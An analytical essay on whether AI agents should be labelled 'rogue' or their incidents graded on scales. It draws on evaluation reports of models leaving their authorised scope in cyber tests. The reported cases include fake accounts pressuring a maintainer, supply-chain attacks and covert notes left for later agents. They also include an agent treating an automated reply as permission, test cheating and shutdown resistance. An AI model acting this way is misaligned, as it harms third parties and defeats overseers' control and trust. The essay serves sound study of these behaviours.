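We can judge what an agent did without judging the agent. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that sorts events into AI incidents and hazards. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) includes a machine-written explanation of one such decision. According to the explanation, unauthorised access and attempts to cause harm are enough for an "incident", even where some of the attacks did no damage.

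The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted unsanctioned actions after its agents misbehaved in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. The models had real internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were switched off. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (8 per cent).

The total hides a large difference between models.

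| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Counting runs seems safer than counting actions. AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. If an agent opens three false accounts to pressure one maintainer, an investigator could count one action or three.

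The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Some prompts were also faulty and led agents to believe they could not solve the task without going outside its scope. The 21 per cent therefore applies only to Mythos 5 in this test, and new runs might give a quite different figure.

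An act is unsanctioned only if it crosses a boundary, and the boundary here was partly unwritten. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, and that AISI meant to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks. AISI concedes that it had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering. Few people would conclude from this that the agents were allowed to deceive a real maintainer, but it is less clear whether leaving a note for other agents on a public website broke any rule an agent could have known about.

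### Rates for models, and a bar for release

AISI then built a simulation based on earlier incidents to measure the behaviour without endangering anyone. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra also posted comments from fake accounts that disputed accurate security reviews.

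Sol and Astra get the same yes-or-no label, because both did it at least once. The rates show that Astra did it more than four times as often as the model before it, and that the behavior became more common over three models from one company.

The rate doesn't show that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. A lenient grader might say that the reply left the decision to Astra, while a strict one would compare Astra to an employee who asks to borrow the company's money, receives an out-of-office message and takes the money. According to Help Net Security, AISI also tried narrower instructions that limited Astra to listed systems inside the local environment, but it still occasionally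 carried out complete attacks.

OpenAI's own measurements seem to point the other way. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, examines OpenAI's figures. In a decoy version of ExploitGym, the misbehaviour rate fell from 55.4 per cent for Sol to zero for Astra, and obedience to bad instructions from other agents on a message board fell from 52 per cent to zero. In realistic work settings, the gap was only two- or threefold. In simulated coding work, where OpenAI grades misbehaviour from severity 1 to severity 3, Astra committed severity 3 acts about half as often as Sol, but severity 1 and 2 acts almost exactly as often.

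The post's explanation is a "whack-a-mole approach" to training, in which OpenAI removes each known fault but not its cause. That is plausible, since the largest improvements came on tests that resemble the July attack, but it isn't the only explanation. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and it says the main limitation of its results is that a model may behave differently when it notices that its surroundings are simulated. Both sets of figures could be accurate if Astra is better in the situations OpenAI tested and worse in AISI's. A single number for Astra's reliability would then depend on which situations it included.

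The way cheating is scored can greatly change a result. METR estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR did not consider either figure robust.

OpenAI scrapped the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users. Her wording implies a scale with a threshold for release. OpenAI could cancel the release without calling the model rogue, which probably made the decision easier.

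Jain described the bar in words, without a figure, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which presumably met the bar, but it would be hard for outsiders to check whether the bar had changed.

The same bar might also become less safe over time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If both models leave their scope in one task out of a thousand, the newer one could do much more damage. A developer that wants to keep the danger constant therefore has to tighten the bar as its models improve.

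### The case for a label and the case for a scale

The best argument for a label is that a legal duty needs a clear starting point. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare portal. If the law had required a company to warn the owner within two days whenever an agent entered a system without permission, nobody would have needed to assess how serious the entry was. Politicians can also write a label into law much more easily than a pair of axes. Britain's prime minister has said it is time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports.

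A label can also protect the person who has to decide. On 27 June, one OpenAI employee decided to let the ExploitGym test continue. A rule that unsanctioned contact between agents always ends the run would have spared the employee that decision.

Both arguments seem right, but they support labeling events more than labeling agents. A company can usually establish from its logs that an agent entered a system without permission. Calling the agent rogue tends to cause disputes about what it wanted and, as OpenAI's critics complained, about whether the word shifts blame away from the company.

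Labels for agents can also be too broad. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal, and that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 12.6 per cent of tests. AISI found that every model it tested for this behaviour attempted it. If one attempt made a model rogue, all the tested models would be rogue, and the label would not help anyone choose between them.

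Applying the label to instances is no better. OpenAI estimated that in about 1 in 400 coding tasks GPT-5.6 Sol did something that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and ...". If the travel agency's forty booking agents misbehaved at that rate and each handled 250 bookings a week, about 19 of them would get the label within a week and about 37 within four weeks. But all forty run the same model and have the same tendency to misbehave, so the label would only show which of them had happened to misbehave so far, while the rate of 1 in 400 applies to all forty from the first day.

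A scale also allows a graded response. METR applies this idea in its proposal to investigate only the worst incidents in depth, which The Decoder covers in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A company could not practically have two outside researchers investigate for six days every time an agent took a shortcut.

People can get used to almost any score on a scale if it rises slowly. Suppose the travel agency accepts a new version of its booking agent whenever the new rate of misbehaviour is no more than a tenth higher than the old one. If the rate starts at 1 per cent and rises by a tenth with each update, it will reach 6.7 per cent after twenty updates, though no single update will have looked alarming. If the agency had also set a limit of 3 per cent in advance, it would have refused the twelfth update.

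A developer that grades its own model's misbehaviour may have an interest in the scores. It can lower an act from severity 3 to severity 2 by deciding that a reasonable user would have expected it. Whether an agent got into Hugging Face is harder to dispute. This potential conflict of interest is a reason to have outsiders do the grading, or at least to publish enough examples for outsiders to regrade.

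### Three rules for drawing the line

People will keep using the word "rogue", so this section compares three rules for applying it. Under the first, an agent is rogue if it meets any of the five criteria. Under the second, it must meet all five. Under the third, it must have a divergent goal and there must be no timely stop. A stop is timely if whoever runs the agent makes it before the unwanted conduct affects real people or systems.

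In the table, "borderline" means the verdict depends on whether a partial match counts, and "unclear" means a missing fact could change the verdict. The last three rows cover AISI's July agent, which tried to get malicious code into a real project, and the two hypothetical agents.

| Case | Any one criterion | All five | Divergent goal and no timely stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Borderline | Not rogue | Borderline |
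| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | Rogue | Not rogue | Borderline |
| Spore.fun's agents | Unclear | Not rogue | Not rogue |
| Tornado Cash | Rogue | Not rogue | Not rogue |
| Models in Palisade's shutdown tests | Rogue | Not rogue | Not rogue |
| Summer Yue's email agent | Borderline | Not rogue | Borderline |
| Gemini in three companies | Unclear | Not rogue | Not rogue |
| The Hugging Face agents | Rogue | Not rogue | Rogue |
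| The agent that wrote email scripts | Rogue | Not rogue | Not rogue |
| AISI's July agent | Borderline | Not rogue | Borderline |
| The forgotten library agent | Rogue | Not rogue | Not rogue |
| The thieves' stolen model | Not rogue | Not rogue | Not rogue |

Under the first rule, five of the nine original cases are rogue, and all nine could be if the doubtful ones were also judged rogue. The rule covers a maths quiz in a laboratory and a program with no goals. The rule, or something close to it, has supporters in practice. Stix and colleagues quote a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that defines loss of control by a list of seven kinds of behaviour joined with "or". One is operating beyond the scope that the designers or operators intended. The list ends with behaviour harmful to humanity, but that condition seems to apply only to the final item, so an agent that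 adds an unrequested seat with more legroom would qualify.

Requiring all five criteria would make the label too narrow. Every case clearly fails at least one of them. An agent that escaped from OpenAI, copied itself round the world and fought off every attempt to stop it would not count as rogue, because everyone would know whose it was and it would fail the ownership criterion. It would also be very hard to establish all five while they still mattered, because nobody is likely to see an unmonitored agent resist being shut down.

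The third rule gives the most sensible verdicts of the three. Under it, the Hugging Face agents are rogue, the Medicare agent and MJ Rathbun are arguable cases, and the agent that wrote the email scripts is not rogue, because somebody found the scripts before any email went out. The rule also fits the expected-harm model, in which a divergent goal does most of its damage when people are slow to notice and stop the agent.

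The verdict depends heavily on what "timely" means. AISI stopped its July agent within an hour of the first alert, and its investigation found no real-world harm, so the agent would not be rogue if a stop only had to come before harm. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert, and the malicious code stayed out of the project because a human maintainer refused it. That test makes the verdict depend on how careful the maintainer was. Asking whether the conduct reached real people before the stop avoids that dependence, and by that standard AISI was too late.

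The rule misses two cases, however "timely" is defined. Gemini got into three companies without a divergent goal, if Google's account is right, and the stolen model does what the thieves want. Someone who wants "rogue" to mean "dangerous" will find these omissions unacceptable. They matter less because other labels cover both cases, since the first is an unauthorised intrusion and the second is a theft.

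The third rule also can be applied only after the agent has acted. A deployer could adapt it by asking, before starting an agent, whether anyone would stop the agent in time if its goal diverged. For OpenAI in June 2026, the answer was probably no, both for the agent that got into the Medicare portal and for the agents in the same training programme that never left their assigned task.
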